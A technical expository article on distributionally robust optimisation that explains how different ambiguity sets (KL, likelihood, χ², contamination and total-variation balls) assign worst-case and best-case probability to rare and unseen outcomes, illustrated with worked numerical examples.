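# Rare and unseen data in learning under distribution shift: worst-case and best-case probabilities and the choice of ambiguity set

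## Background: rare data, unseen data and sets of plausible distributions

In statistics and machine learning, an *ambiguity set* is a collection of probability distributions, any of which might plausibly govern the data that a learner encounters after training. The learner, which can be any person or program that uses data to make decisions, looks for a decision that works well across the set, usually by planning for the worst distribution in it and sometimes by planning for the best. Operations researchers, statisticians, economists and philosophers have all worked with such sets under different names. The set's construction and size determine how much probability a learner planning for the worst or best case assigns to an outcome that appears only once, or never, in the training data.

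### Learning from a finite sample

Training usually starts from a sample of n observations z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from a distribution P that nobody knows. Each candidate decision x (a forecast, a stock level, the weights of a neural network) has a loss ℓ(x, z) on each observation. Ideally the learner would minimise expected loss under P. Since P is out of reach, the learner minimises the average loss on the sample:

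minimise over x:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(x, zᵢ)

This is *empirical risk minimisation*. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) treats it as ordinary expected-loss minimisation with the observed frequencies in place of P. Those frequencies form the *nominal distribution*, P̂.

To illustrate the substitution, suppose there are 20 observations, four possible outcomes and one fixed decision, so that each outcome has a single loss.

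| Outcome | Times seen | Nominal probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The nominal expected loss is 0.45, and almost half of it comes from a single observation of C. Replacing an A with a second C would have raised the figure to 0.65, and replacing the only C with an A would have lowered it to 0.25. D has the largest loss but contributes nothing, however large its loss, because it was not observed. Observed frequencies are unbiased, in the sense that D's frequency averaged over many samples equals its true probability. But in any one sample, they assign all the probability to outcomes in that sample, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out.

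The distribution may also change between training and deployment, which is called *distribution shift*. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish changes in the probabilities from changes in the *support*, the set of outcomes that can occur. The training and deployment supports may match, the training support may be wider, the deployment support may be wider, or the two may overlap only in part. The standard remedy, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its deployment probability to its training probability. This works as long as the training support covers the deployment support. If D can occur in deployment but the training support contains only A, B and C, there are no examples of D to weight. Fang and colleagues handle outcomes outside the training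 support by using validation data that include them, so a learner without such data needs another approach.

### Why an outcome may be missing

A count of zero has three different explanations. Suppose an engineer keeps a failure log for a plant's air-cooled pumps, and it has no entries for seized bearings or coolant leaks.

Seized bearings may just be rare. An outcome with true probability 0.05 has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 independent draws (0.95²⁰), and one with probability 0.01 has about an 82% chance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives a real example from 2006, when New Zealand's health ministry reported 58 new cancers among Māori women and girls under 30. These fell into 37 of the 75 types in the study, but the lack of cases of the other 38 types does not show that they cannot occur in that group.

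Even a longer log would not have shown a coolant leak, because air-cooled pumps have no coolant. If the plant buys liquid-cooled pumps, leaks become possible. This is *support shift*, in which an outcome that had zero probability in training becomes possible in deployment. If the plant instead keeps only air-cooled pumps, leaks remain impossible and any money spent on preventing them is wasted.

The log would look the same under either explanation. More entries from the same pumps would help the engineer assess bearing failures, because a rare failure eventually appears or else its plausible probability shrinks. They wouldn't show whether leaks are coming. The engineer has to know something about the plant's plans to judge that.

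### Two estimates from the counts alone

When chance is the explanation, two old tools give numbers without an ambiguity set. The first estimates the *missing mass*, the total true probability of all outcomes missing from the sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The estimate is the number of outcomes that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size n. Kalai and Vempala (2023) use this form in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In the example, only C appears once, so the estimate is 1/20, or 0.05.

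Counting singletons measures how often an observation is new relative to the rest of the sample. If we remove each of the 20 observations in turn, the other 19 contain its outcome for every A and every B, but not for the lone C. One observation in 20 was therefore new, which is a fair guess at how often the next observation will be new. If outcome u has probability p(u), the expected missing mass is Σ p(u)(1 − p(u))ⁿ, and the expected singleton fraction is the same sum with n − 1 in the exponent. The two differ by at most 1/n.

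A small bias does not make the estimate precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of Good–Turing between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. At n = 20 that suggests a typical error of about 0.17 under the least favourable distribution, more than three times the estimate itself. Nor does some cleverer estimator do well everywhere: *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) recalls a proof that without assumptions about the distribution no estimator of the missing mass is consistent. The 0.05 is also a total. If D is the only thing the sample could have missed, D gets all of it, but if there are ten other possibilities that nobody listed, they share it. (Laplace's older method adds one to every count, which gives D 1/24, or about 0.04, and it needs the full list of outcomes in advance.)

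The other tool bounds the probability of one particular unseen outcome. If D has true probability θ, the chance of never seeing it in n draws is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the θ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − θ)²⁰ = 0.05,  so  θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and −ln 0.05 is close to 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n (here 0.15). Statisticians call this the rule of three.

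The bound holds for an outcome chosen before seeing the data. Painsky warns against looking first and then applying it to every outcome that did not appear, because the chance that at least one bound fails grows with the number of bounds. A crude correction divides the 5% chance of failure by the number of possible outcomes. For the 58 cancers, the original bound is about 0.05 for one type named in advance, and the corrected bound is about 0.13 for any of the 75 types. Painsky derives a bound that does not depend on the number of types, and for 58 cases it is about 0.09.

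Even the lower of the example's two probabilities, 0.05, changes the decision problem, because D alone then contributes 0.5 to the expected loss, more than A, B and C together did under P̂. At 0.139, D contributes 1.39. Both calculations assume that the next observation comes from the same distribution as the first 20, so if the plant has changed its pumps, they apply only to the old ones.

### Ambiguity sets

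An ambiguity set makes room for change of that kind. The usual construction is a ball around the nominal distribution:

U = { Q : d(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ }

The number ρ is the *radius*, and the rule d for measuring distance is the *shape*. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace sets of this kind to work in the 2010s. Earlier researchers, starting with Herbert Scarf in his 1958 study of stock ordering, mostly fixed a few properties, such as the mean and variance, and included every distribution that had them. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so those sets still contain distributions that ample data would rule out. The designer of a ball can instead shrink its radius, to zero if necessary.

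The two ends of that scale are familiar methods. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a set holding only the true distribution gives ordinary expected-loss minimisation, while a set holding every distribution on the possible outcomes gives pure worst-case planning, where only the worst outcome counts. In the example, the set holding only P̂ gives an expected loss of 0.45, and the set of all distributions gives 10.

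The set's shape heavily affects what happens to D in between. Some shapes admit members that *pop* D, giving it positive probability although P̂ gives it none. Others allow only new weights on A, B and C, whatever the radius, and some of those let a member *suppress* C, taking its probability to zero. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, want a set whose members have varied supports, stay consistent with the nominal distribution and lead to a tractable problem. Their method controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P̂‖Q), which allows Q to give positive probability to new outcomes. This divergence is a φ-divergence, one of a family of measures built on ratios of probabilities, so Wen and Yang are too broad when they reject the family on the grounds that members of such a set cannot leave the nominal support.

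For a given decision x, the *worst-case distribution* is the member of U with the highest expected loss, and the *best-case distribution* is the member with the lowest:

worst case:  max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)]
best case:  min over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)]

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) chooses the x that minimises the worst-case figure, while *distributionally optimistic optimisation* (DOO) minimises the best-case figure.

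Applied to an event E instead of a loss, the same two operations give its *upper probability* and *lower probability*:

P̄(E) = max over Q in U of Q(E)
P̲(E) = min over Q in U of Q(E)

If no member of the set attains the minimum or maximum, the infimum or supremum is used instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains these terms, calls the set a *credal set*, and gives Daniel Ellsberg's urn as an example. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. The upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its complement.

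Robust optimisation and the theory of imprecise probability developed largely separately, but they share a worst-case quantity. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) states that if the ambiguity set is the credal set, the worst-case expected loss in robust optimisation is the upper expectation in imprecise probability. The upper probability of an event D is then the worst-case expected loss of a bet that loses 1 if D happens and nothing otherwise.

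When the ambiguity set is centred on the observed frequencies P̂, D's lower probability P̲(D) is zero. The distance from P̂ to itself is zero, so P̂ belongs to the set whatever the set's radius or shape, and P̂ assigns D zero probability. Enlarging the set or changing its shape can therefore change only the upper probability P̄(D). Chen and colleagues also allow a smoothed centre, such as a Bayesian prediction. If that centre assigns D a positive probability, the lower probability can be above zero as long as the set is small.

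### Planning for the worst, the best or a mixture

Because D's lower probability stays at zero, cautious and optimistic learners treat unseen outcomes in opposite ways. If D has a loss of 10 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, the worst-case distribution gives D its full upper probability, P̄(D), and the best-case distribution gives it zero. If other outcomes also carry losses, as in the example, the worst-case distribution may have to divide its limited distance between D and those outcomes, so D may get less than P̄(D). If D instead has a loss of −10, the optimistic learner gives it up to its upper probability and the cautious learner gives it zero.

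The cautious rule has a well-known justification from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, that person acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged every option by its lowest expected utility across the set. This rule is called *maximin expected utility*. Most of the conditions, such as transitivity, are standard. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires that a person indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In the theorem, the set comes from preferences rather than data. As Bariletto and colleagues observe, its size therefore reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how much the decision-maker dislikes not knowing. Two people with identical samples can therefore hold different sets without either being mistaken.

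Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares cautious and optimistic rules for choosing among six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin, the cautious rule, picks the gamble that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. The best-case rule picks one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, because its expected value is 2.88 when the probability of heads is 0.28. A third gamble pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value runs from 2.28 to 2.70. That is good across most of the range, but neither rule picks this gamble, because its worst case is below 2.35 and its best case is below 2.88.

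Maximin can look unreasonable because a tiny difference in the lowest expected utilities can decide the choice. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) gives the example of one action with an expected utility between 4.8 and 6.0 and another between 4.7 and 950. Maximin chooses the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher. Maximin can also reject bets one at a time that would be profitable together. Suppose a coin's bias is wholly unknown. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet on the same toss wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A learner that judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

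Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. Fix a number α between 0 and 1, and score each option by

α × (worst-case value) + (1 − α) × (best-case value)

At α = 1 this rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it is the best-case rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes how Hurwicz, later with Kenneth Arrow, characterised all the rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. The version for sets of distributions replaces the single outcomes in the original rule with lower and upper expectations. Denoeux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls α a pessimism index and reports one interpretation of it as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will resolve badly.

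In Pittarelli's case, the rule switches to the second action once α drops below about 0.9999. In Troffaes's, it chooses the neglected gamble for every α between 1/7 and 5/6. An unseen outcome D has a lower probability of zero, so only the upper probability P̄(D) contributes to the mixture. The learner acts as if D's probability were α × P̄(D) when D is the only outcome that causes a loss, and (1 − α) × P̄(D) when D is the only one that brings a gain. With an upper probability of 0.139 and α = 0.8, these values are 0.11 and 0.03.

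## Divergence balls: reweighting what was seen

φ-divergences use ratios of new to nominal probabilities, so the denominator is zero for an unseen outcome such as D. How a divergence is defined in that case determines whether D can get any probability.

### Two limits that sort the divergences

Each φ-divergence takes a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averages it over the nominal distribution:

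D_φ(Q, P̂) = Σ P̂(z) φ(t),  where t = Q(z) / P̂(z)

An outcome that keeps its probability has t = 1 and adds nothing to the distance. Different choices of φ give different shapes. The function t log t − t + 1 gives KL(Q‖P̂), the distance behind the KL ball, and −log t + t − 1 gives KL(P̂‖Q), the distance behind the likelihood ball. (Logarithms here are natural. The terms in t and 1 cancel when summed over a whole distribution, and serve only to keep φ from going negative.)

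Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, classify these functions by their behaviour at the two extremes of t.

Suppressing an observed outcome z means giving it zero probability, which sets t = 0 and adds P̂(z) × φ(0) to the distance. If φ(0) is finite, a large enough ball contains distributions that suppress z, but if φ(t) grows without limit as t approaches 0, no ball of finite radius does.

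To analyse popping, we can hold the new probability fixed at q and let the nominal probability p shrink towards zero. With t = q/p, the outcome's contribution to the divergence is p × φ(t) = q × φ(t)/t, which tends to q times the limit of φ(t)/t as t goes to infinity. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025), like most of the literature, uses this limit to define the contribution when p is exactly zero. If the limit is a finite number s, popping an outcome to probability q adds s × q to the divergence. An infinite limit rules out popping at every radius.

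| Divergence | φ(t) | φ(t) as t → 0 | φ(t)/t as t → ∞ | Suppresses | Pops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ | yes | no |
| Modified χ² | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | yes | no |
| Likelihood (Burg) | −log t + t − 1 | ∞ | 1 | no | yes |
| χ² | (t − 1)²/t | ∞ | 1 | no | yes |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ | yes | yes |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| J-divergence | (t − 1) log t | ∞ | ∞ | no | no |

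Exchanging Q and P̂ in a divergence swaps its two limits. KL and the likelihood divergence are related in this way, as are the two versions of χ². The limits of a symmetric divergence are therefore either both finite or both infinite. The J-divergence is the sum of KL and the likelihood divergence, which each contribute one infinite limit, so both of its limits are infinite.

A "yes" in the table still depends on the radius. Removing C from the running example and scaling up A and B to sum to one gives a KL distance of log(1/0.95), or about 0.051. A KL ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains distributions that give C probability zero, so C's lower probability is zero. In the likelihood ball of the same radius, C's probability is at least 0.0027.

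Divergence names can mislead because papers use them inconsistently. Love and Bayraksan note that several earlier papers use "Kullback–Leibler" for what the table calls the likelihood divergence, and Kuhn and colleagues use "Pearson χ²" for the modified version. Whether a method can pop is therefore better judged from φ, or from the order of the arguments, than from the name. Even φ may not be enough, because much of the literature, as Kuhn and colleagues note, works with a *restricted* set, which keeps only the distributions whose support lies inside the nominal support. Nothing pops in a restricted Hellinger ball, even though the table lists Hellinger as a divergence that can pop.

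### The upper probability of an unseen outcome

D's upper probability is 0 at every radius in the KL ball, but in the likelihood ball it is positive at every radius above zero and has a simple formula.

Suppose a member Q gives D probability δ and divides the remaining 1 − δ among A, B and C. Only the seen outcomes contribute to KL(P̂‖Q) = Σ P̂(z) log(P̂(z)/Q(z)). The sum is smallest when they all shrink in the same proportion, so that Q(z) = (1 − δ)P̂(z), and it then equals −log(1 − δ). This has to be at most the radius ε, which gives

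P̄(D) = 1 − exp(−ε)

At ε = 0.1 the upper probability is 0.095.

The ball's name suggests another way to see this. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, start from the likelihood of the data, meaning the probability that a candidate distribution gives to the sample the learner actually has. They keep every distribution whose likelihood is high enough. With n observations, KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ ε is the same condition as

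likelihood under Q ≥ exp(−nε) × likelihood under P̂

For 20 observations and ε = 0.1, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Giving D probability δ multiplies the likelihood of a sample without D by at most (1 − δ)²⁰, which stays above exp(−2) as long as δ is at most 0.095. A distribution that gives C probability zero makes the sample impossible, since the sample contains C. Replacing 0.135 with 0.05 in the same inequality gives the 95% bound of 0.139 for an outcome absent from 20 draws, so this bound is the upper probability in a likelihood ball of radius 0.15.

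The formula does not depend on what D is. The engineer with the pump log gets an upper probability of 0.095 for a coolant leak and the same for a meteorite landing on the pump house. All unseen outcomes combined also have an upper probability of 0.095, since they share the mass δ. The model rules out distributions that fit the data badly, but the log contains neither leaks nor meteorites, so a distribution with a 9.5% chance of meteorites fits it exactly as well as one with a 9.5% chance of leaks. Wang and colleagues' claim that their model rules out unrealistic distributions therefore holds only for those that fit the data badly.

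Kuhn and colleagues point out that when outcomes are numbers without an upper limit and φ can pop, a distribution in the ball can place the same fixed probability on an unseen point at any distance from the data. No bounded region then holds nearly all the probability for every distribution in the ball. If losses are unbounded too, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Anyone using such a ball therefore has to decide which outcomes are possible before computing anything, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

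Other popping divergences follow the same pattern. Scaling the seen outcomes by 1 − δ is always the closest way to make room, so the upper probability of an unseen outcome is the δ that solves

φ(1 − δ) + s × δ = radius

where s is again the limit of φ(t)/t. At radius 0.1, χ² gives 0.091 and Hellinger gives 0.0975. These hardly differ from the likelihood ball.

### Why only the costliest outcome pops

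In the worst-case distribution D has to compete with the other outcomes, including any others that nobody has seen.

If there were a fifth outcome E, also unseen, with a loss of 9.9 against D's 10, the worst-case distribution would give it zero probability. Popping either D or E to probability q adds s × q to the distance, so moving any probability from E to D would raise the expected loss without changing the distance. An unseen outcome also stays at zero if its loss is lower than that of a seen outcome, because the slope of φ never exceeds s, and so adding q to a seen outcome never adds more distance than popping an unseen one. If D's loss were 3, below C's 4, the worst case would raise C and leave D at zero. Love and Bayraksan prove that, in general, only the outcome with the highest loss overall can pop, although several can share the mass if they tie.

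With D's loss back at 10 and no E, the worst case over the likelihood ball is easy to work out. Consider moving a sliver of probability from a seen outcome z to D. This raises the expected loss at a rate of 10 − ℓ(z), and raises the divergence at a rate of P̂(z)/Q(z). At the worst case the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every seen outcome, or a further exchange would increase the loss. Calling the common ratio λ,

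Q(z) = λ P̂(z) / (10 − ℓ(z)) for A, B and C, and D gets the remainder

At this radius, λ is 8.59 and the worst-case expected loss is 10 − λ = 1.41. In the KL ball, the worst-case probability of each z is proportional to its nominal probability times exp(θℓ(z)), with θ about 0.36 at this radius.

| Outcome | Loss | Nominal | Worst case, KL ball, radius 0.1 | Worst case, likelihood ball, radius 0.1 |
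|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.553 | 0.601 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.072 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Expected loss | | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.41 |

D gets probability 0.088, slightly less than its upper probability of 0.095, because raising C relative to A and B uses part of the radius. The KL ball more than triples the probability of C, the worst outcome in the data, and leaves D's unchanged.

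At very small radii, even the likelihood ball's worst case gives D no probability. Popping D adds distance in proportion to the probability moved, while a small reweighting of seen outcomes adds distance in proportion to its square. Tiny adjustments to A, B and C therefore raise the loss more for the same distance. In this example, D receives probability in the worst case only when the radius exceeds about 0.007.

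Love and Bayraksan's numerical example shows the same behaviour in a planning problem. A planner chooses the capacity of two electricity generators before knowing demand or whether the generators will be available. Love and Bayraksan drew six of the original test problem's 1,280 possible scenarios, and the second of the six is the most expensive. In the first three rows below, the planner has seen each of the six once, so each has a nominal probability of 1/6. In the last row, the planner has never seen the second scenario and has seen the other five once each. Love and Bayraksan set every radius to give an approximate 95% confidence region.

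| Divergence | Radius | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified χ² | 1.845 | 0.135 | 0.635 | 0.229 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 0.9225 | 0.105 | 0.721 | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Likelihood | 0.9225 | 0.064 | 0.775 | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Likelihood, scenario 2 unseen | 1.107 | 0.107 | 0.627 | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

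In the last row, a scenario that the planner has never seen gets 63% of the probability, close to the formula's upper limit of 1 − exp(−1.107), or 67%. With only five observations, a 95% region is wide enough to allow most of the probability to fall on one unseen point.

The modified χ² row shows suppression, starting with the lowest-loss scenarios. As the radius grows, modified χ² removes scenarios one at a time, while KL keeps them all until it simultaneously removes all but the highest-loss one. For six equally likely scenarios, KL does this at a radius of log 6, about 1.8. In the running example, modified χ² removes A at a radius of about 4.2 and B at 19, whereas KL removes both at log 20, about 3.0.

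### How far a rare event can rise

C has a nominal probability of one in twenty. Many important events are far rarer but still have positive probability under the nominal distribution, especially if that distribution is a fitted model rather than a table of frequencies.

Take an event with nominal probability p and ask for its upper probability q. The closest way to raise it is to scale everything inside the event up by one factor and everything outside down by another. This follows from the convexity of φ, and it reduces the problem to two outcomes:

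p φ(q/p) + (1 − p) φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = radius

For modified χ², the left side simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so q = p + √(radius × p(1 − p)). When p is small, q is roughly p + √(radius × p).

For KL the main term is q log(q/p). When p is tiny, log(1/p) swamps the rest, and q is approximately ε/log(1/p).

For the likelihood ball, the terms that contain p vanish as p approaches 0, leaving −log(1 − q) = ε. So q approaches 1 − exp(−ε), the same value as for an event that never occurred.

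*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases, so CVaR at β = 0.95 is the average over the worst 5%. Love and Bayraksan show that it is also a worst-case expectation, with a φ(t) that is 0 for t up to 1/(1 − β) and infinite above that. An event's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β), so q = p/(1 − β), capped at 1. This set can suppress but cannot pop. With β = 0.9 in the running example, B and C each get 0.5 and the CVaR is 2.5. A and D get no probability, so D's loss doesn't affect the result.

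The radii in the next table are comparable for small changes. Near t = 1 the modified χ² function is twice as large as the other two, so its radius is 2 where theirs is 1.

| Nominal probability | CVaR, β = 0.95 | Modified χ², radius 2 | KL, radius 1 | Likelihood, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.22 | 0.635 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
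| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 |

At one in twenty, the three divergences are within a factor of two of each other. At one in a million, KL allows about 9.5% and modified χ² about 0.14%, nearly seventy times less. (The approximation ε/log(1/p) gives 7.2% for KL here. It becomes accurate only slowly.)

The KL column also has a gap at the bottom, where an event with a nominal probability of one in a trillion can reach about 4% but an event with probability zero stays at zero. Whether a KL ball protects against D can therefore depend on whether somebody first smoothed the nominal distribution by an amount too small to detect in any data. The likelihood column has no such gap, and modified χ² raises tiny probabilities so little that the gap makes little practical difference.

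Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove the general version for events that become ever rarer. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, the upper probability falls to zero at a rate set by how fast φ grows. If φ(t)/t has a finite limit, the upper probability settles at a positive constant. That constant solves the equation given above for unseen outcomes. (Their printed statement has a minus sign where the proof requires a plus.)

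Kuhn and colleagues call the whole curve, from p = 0 to p = 1, a *worst-case probability map*. For any φ that cannot pop and is continuous at 1, they prove that an event's upper probability depends only on its nominal probability, through a continuous concave function that equals 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. Because the function is concave, the multiplier q/p never increases with p, so the probability of a rare event grows by at least as large a factor as that of a common one. The proof requires a φ that cannot pop because an unseen outcome and a contradiction both have nominal probability zero, but in the likelihood ball their upper probabilities are 1 − exp(−ε) and 0, so the upper probability there is not a function of p alone.

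Inverting the map gives the nominal probability needed to meet a safety requirement. Suppose a plant must keep the probability of a certain failure below 1% under every distribution in the set. For a KL ball of radius 0.1, the nominal probability has to be below about one in six million. For modified χ² at the matching radius of 0.2, one in 2,200 is enough. For the likelihood ball of radius 0.1, no nominal probability is low enough, because even a failure with nominal probability zero has an upper probability of 0.095. Even twenty thousand observations could not establish a rate of one in six million, so in practice the plant cannot meet the KL requirement either unless it has some other ground for its nominal figure.

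The slow decline under KL causes problems for models of extremes such as floods and insurance losses. If the nominal probability of a loss above x is exp(−x), then log(1/p) is x, and the worst-case probability in a KL ball falls only as fast as ε/x. A distribution with such a tail has an infinite mean. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) show that KL balls around standard extreme-value models contain such distributions however small the radius, and call the resulting worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting".

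Blanchet and Murthy use Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that gives KL at α = 1. For α above 1, the upper probability of an event with nominal probability p shrinks like p raised to the power (α − 1)/α, so α = 2 gives a square root, much like modified χ². At a radius of 0.1, a nominal probability of one in a million can rise to about 14 in a million with α = 5, and to 1.2% with KL. They treat the choice of α as a matter of expert judgement about the tail. A modeller who distrusts the fitted model can still choose α = 1, but the estimates will be very pessimistic.

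### When to allow popping and suppressing

Love and Bayraksan suggest avoiding divergences that can suppress scenarios when the observed data are of high quality. If the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion, they think the option to suppress may make the solution more robust. They recommend a divergence that cannot pop scenarios when the scenarios come strictly from observation and the problem is not well understood theoretically. Divergences that can pop suit a mixture of observations and expert opinion about scenarios nobody has seen.

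*Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) follows nearly the same rule. It allows popping only if expert opinion, surveys or domain knowledge point to plausible scenarios outside the data. It chooses KL for its own problem of uncertain ride demand because KL excludes popping.

Suppression helps a cautious planner discard bad records only if those records have low costs, because the worst case removes low-cost outcomes, as it did with scenarios 4 to 6 under modified χ². If C is a recording error, the worst case in a KL ball raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.165 instead of discarding it. Discarding high-cost bad records requires a best-case distribution.

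The advice on popping is unsafe if the planner expects support shift. The pump log is purely observational, so an engineer who followed the advice would choose a divergence such as KL. When the liquid-cooled pumps arrive, leaks would still have an upper probability of zero, however large the radius.

Let D be the leak, and suppose the engineer can pay a fee to reduce its loss from 10 to 0. Under the KL ball, this protection is worth nothing. Under the likelihood ball of radius 0.1, it lowers the worst-case expected loss from 1.41 to 1.05, so the engineer would pay up to 0.36. At that price, the protection is worth buying if the new pumps leak 5% of the time, because it saves 0.5 on average, but the money is wasted if the plant keeps its air-cooled pumps.

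The original advice has some merit. A ball can pop only an outcome that somebody has listed with a loss attached, and people who know nothing beyond their observations may have nothing to list. An engineer who has heard about the new pumps arguably has domain knowledge, so the 2026 version of the rule would allow popping. The hard case is a planner who expects change but cannot say what it will bring. That planner needs only one entry, for "something else", with a loss as high as the planner thinks credible, because all unseen outcomes share the same mass and only the one with the highest loss gets any in the worst case. The answer then depends heavily on that guess. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 raises the worst-case expected loss at radius 0.1 from 1.41 to about 96.

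## Contamination and total variation: adding arbitrary mass

A planner who uses a likelihood ball has to convert its radius to find the maximum probability of an unseen outcome. Robust statistics has an older ambiguity set whose radius is already that probability.

### Huber contamination

Suppose the plant with the pump log replaces a few machines, and the engineer expects liquid-cooled pumps to supply a tenth of next year's entries. The other nine tenths should look like the old log. About the new tenth the engineer knows nothing. The plausible distributions are then

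Q = (1 − ε)P̂ + εR

where ε is 0.1 and R can be any distribution.

Statisticians call this *Huber contamination*, after Peter Huber, who proposed the model in 1964 for samples in which a small share of the observations comes from an unknown source. Chen and colleagues apply it to deployment, where they assume that the training data are clean but a share ε of the deployment data can be anything. In imprecise probability, ε can also be the probability that the learner's source of information is unreliable.

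The expected loss under Q is (1 − ε) times the nominal expected loss plus ε times the expected loss under R. Only R is free to vary, and no average can exceed the largest value in it, so the worst R puts all its probability on the costliest outcome:

worst-case loss = (1 − ε) × mean loss + ε × largest possible loss

In the running example this is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.405, and D gets probability 0.1.

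Under contamination, each event keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its nominal probability. Conversely, if every event keeps at least that fraction under Q, subtracting (1 − ε)P̂ from Q leaves a non-negative remainder of total mass ε, which serves as εR. The set is therefore a ball, where the distance from P̂ to Q is the largest proportion of its nominal probability that any event loses. This ball can pop D but cannot suppress C, whose lower probability is 0.045. In the worst case, D gets all of ε, however small ε is, whereas in the likelihood ball's worst case D stayed at zero until the radius passed about 0.007.

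### Deleting easy data, and total variation

The mixture can also run the other way, with the training data as the contaminated side:

P̂ = (1 − ε)Q + εR

In the reverse set, Q is what remains after deleting a share ε of the data and rescaling the rest. This would suit an engineer who suspects that up to a tenth of the log came from machines that will be gone next year, but doesn't know which tenth. The worst case deletes the entries with the lowest losses, so its expected loss is CVaR at β = ε, which for ε = 0.1 is the average over the worst 90% of losses. Like any CVaR set, the reverse set can suppress outcomes (give observed ones zero probability) but can't pop them (give unseen ones positive probability).

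*Total variation* allows both changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. (The L1 distance common in work on exploration is exactly twice as large.) Two distributions at distance ε have a shared part S with weight 1 − ε and differ in the rest:

P̂ = (1 − ε)S + εR₁
Q = (1 − ε)S + εR₂

To get from P̂ to Q, we delete R₁ and put R₂ in its place. The worst case deletes the easiest data and adds the costliest outcome, so the expected loss combines a CVaR term with the largest possible loss. Chen and colleagues use this decomposition to prove a formula that Kuhn and colleagues derive by duality. (Kuhn and colleagues' informal description has the high-loss outcomes moving, but their proof moves the low-loss ones.)

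With ε = 0.1, the three sets give these worst cases in the running example:

| Set | Worst-case expected loss | A | B | C | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P̂ alone | mean | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Contamination | (1 − ε) × mean + ε × largest loss | 0.63 | 0.225 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 1.405 |
| Reverse set | CVaR at β = ε | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total variation | (1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × largest loss | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.45 |

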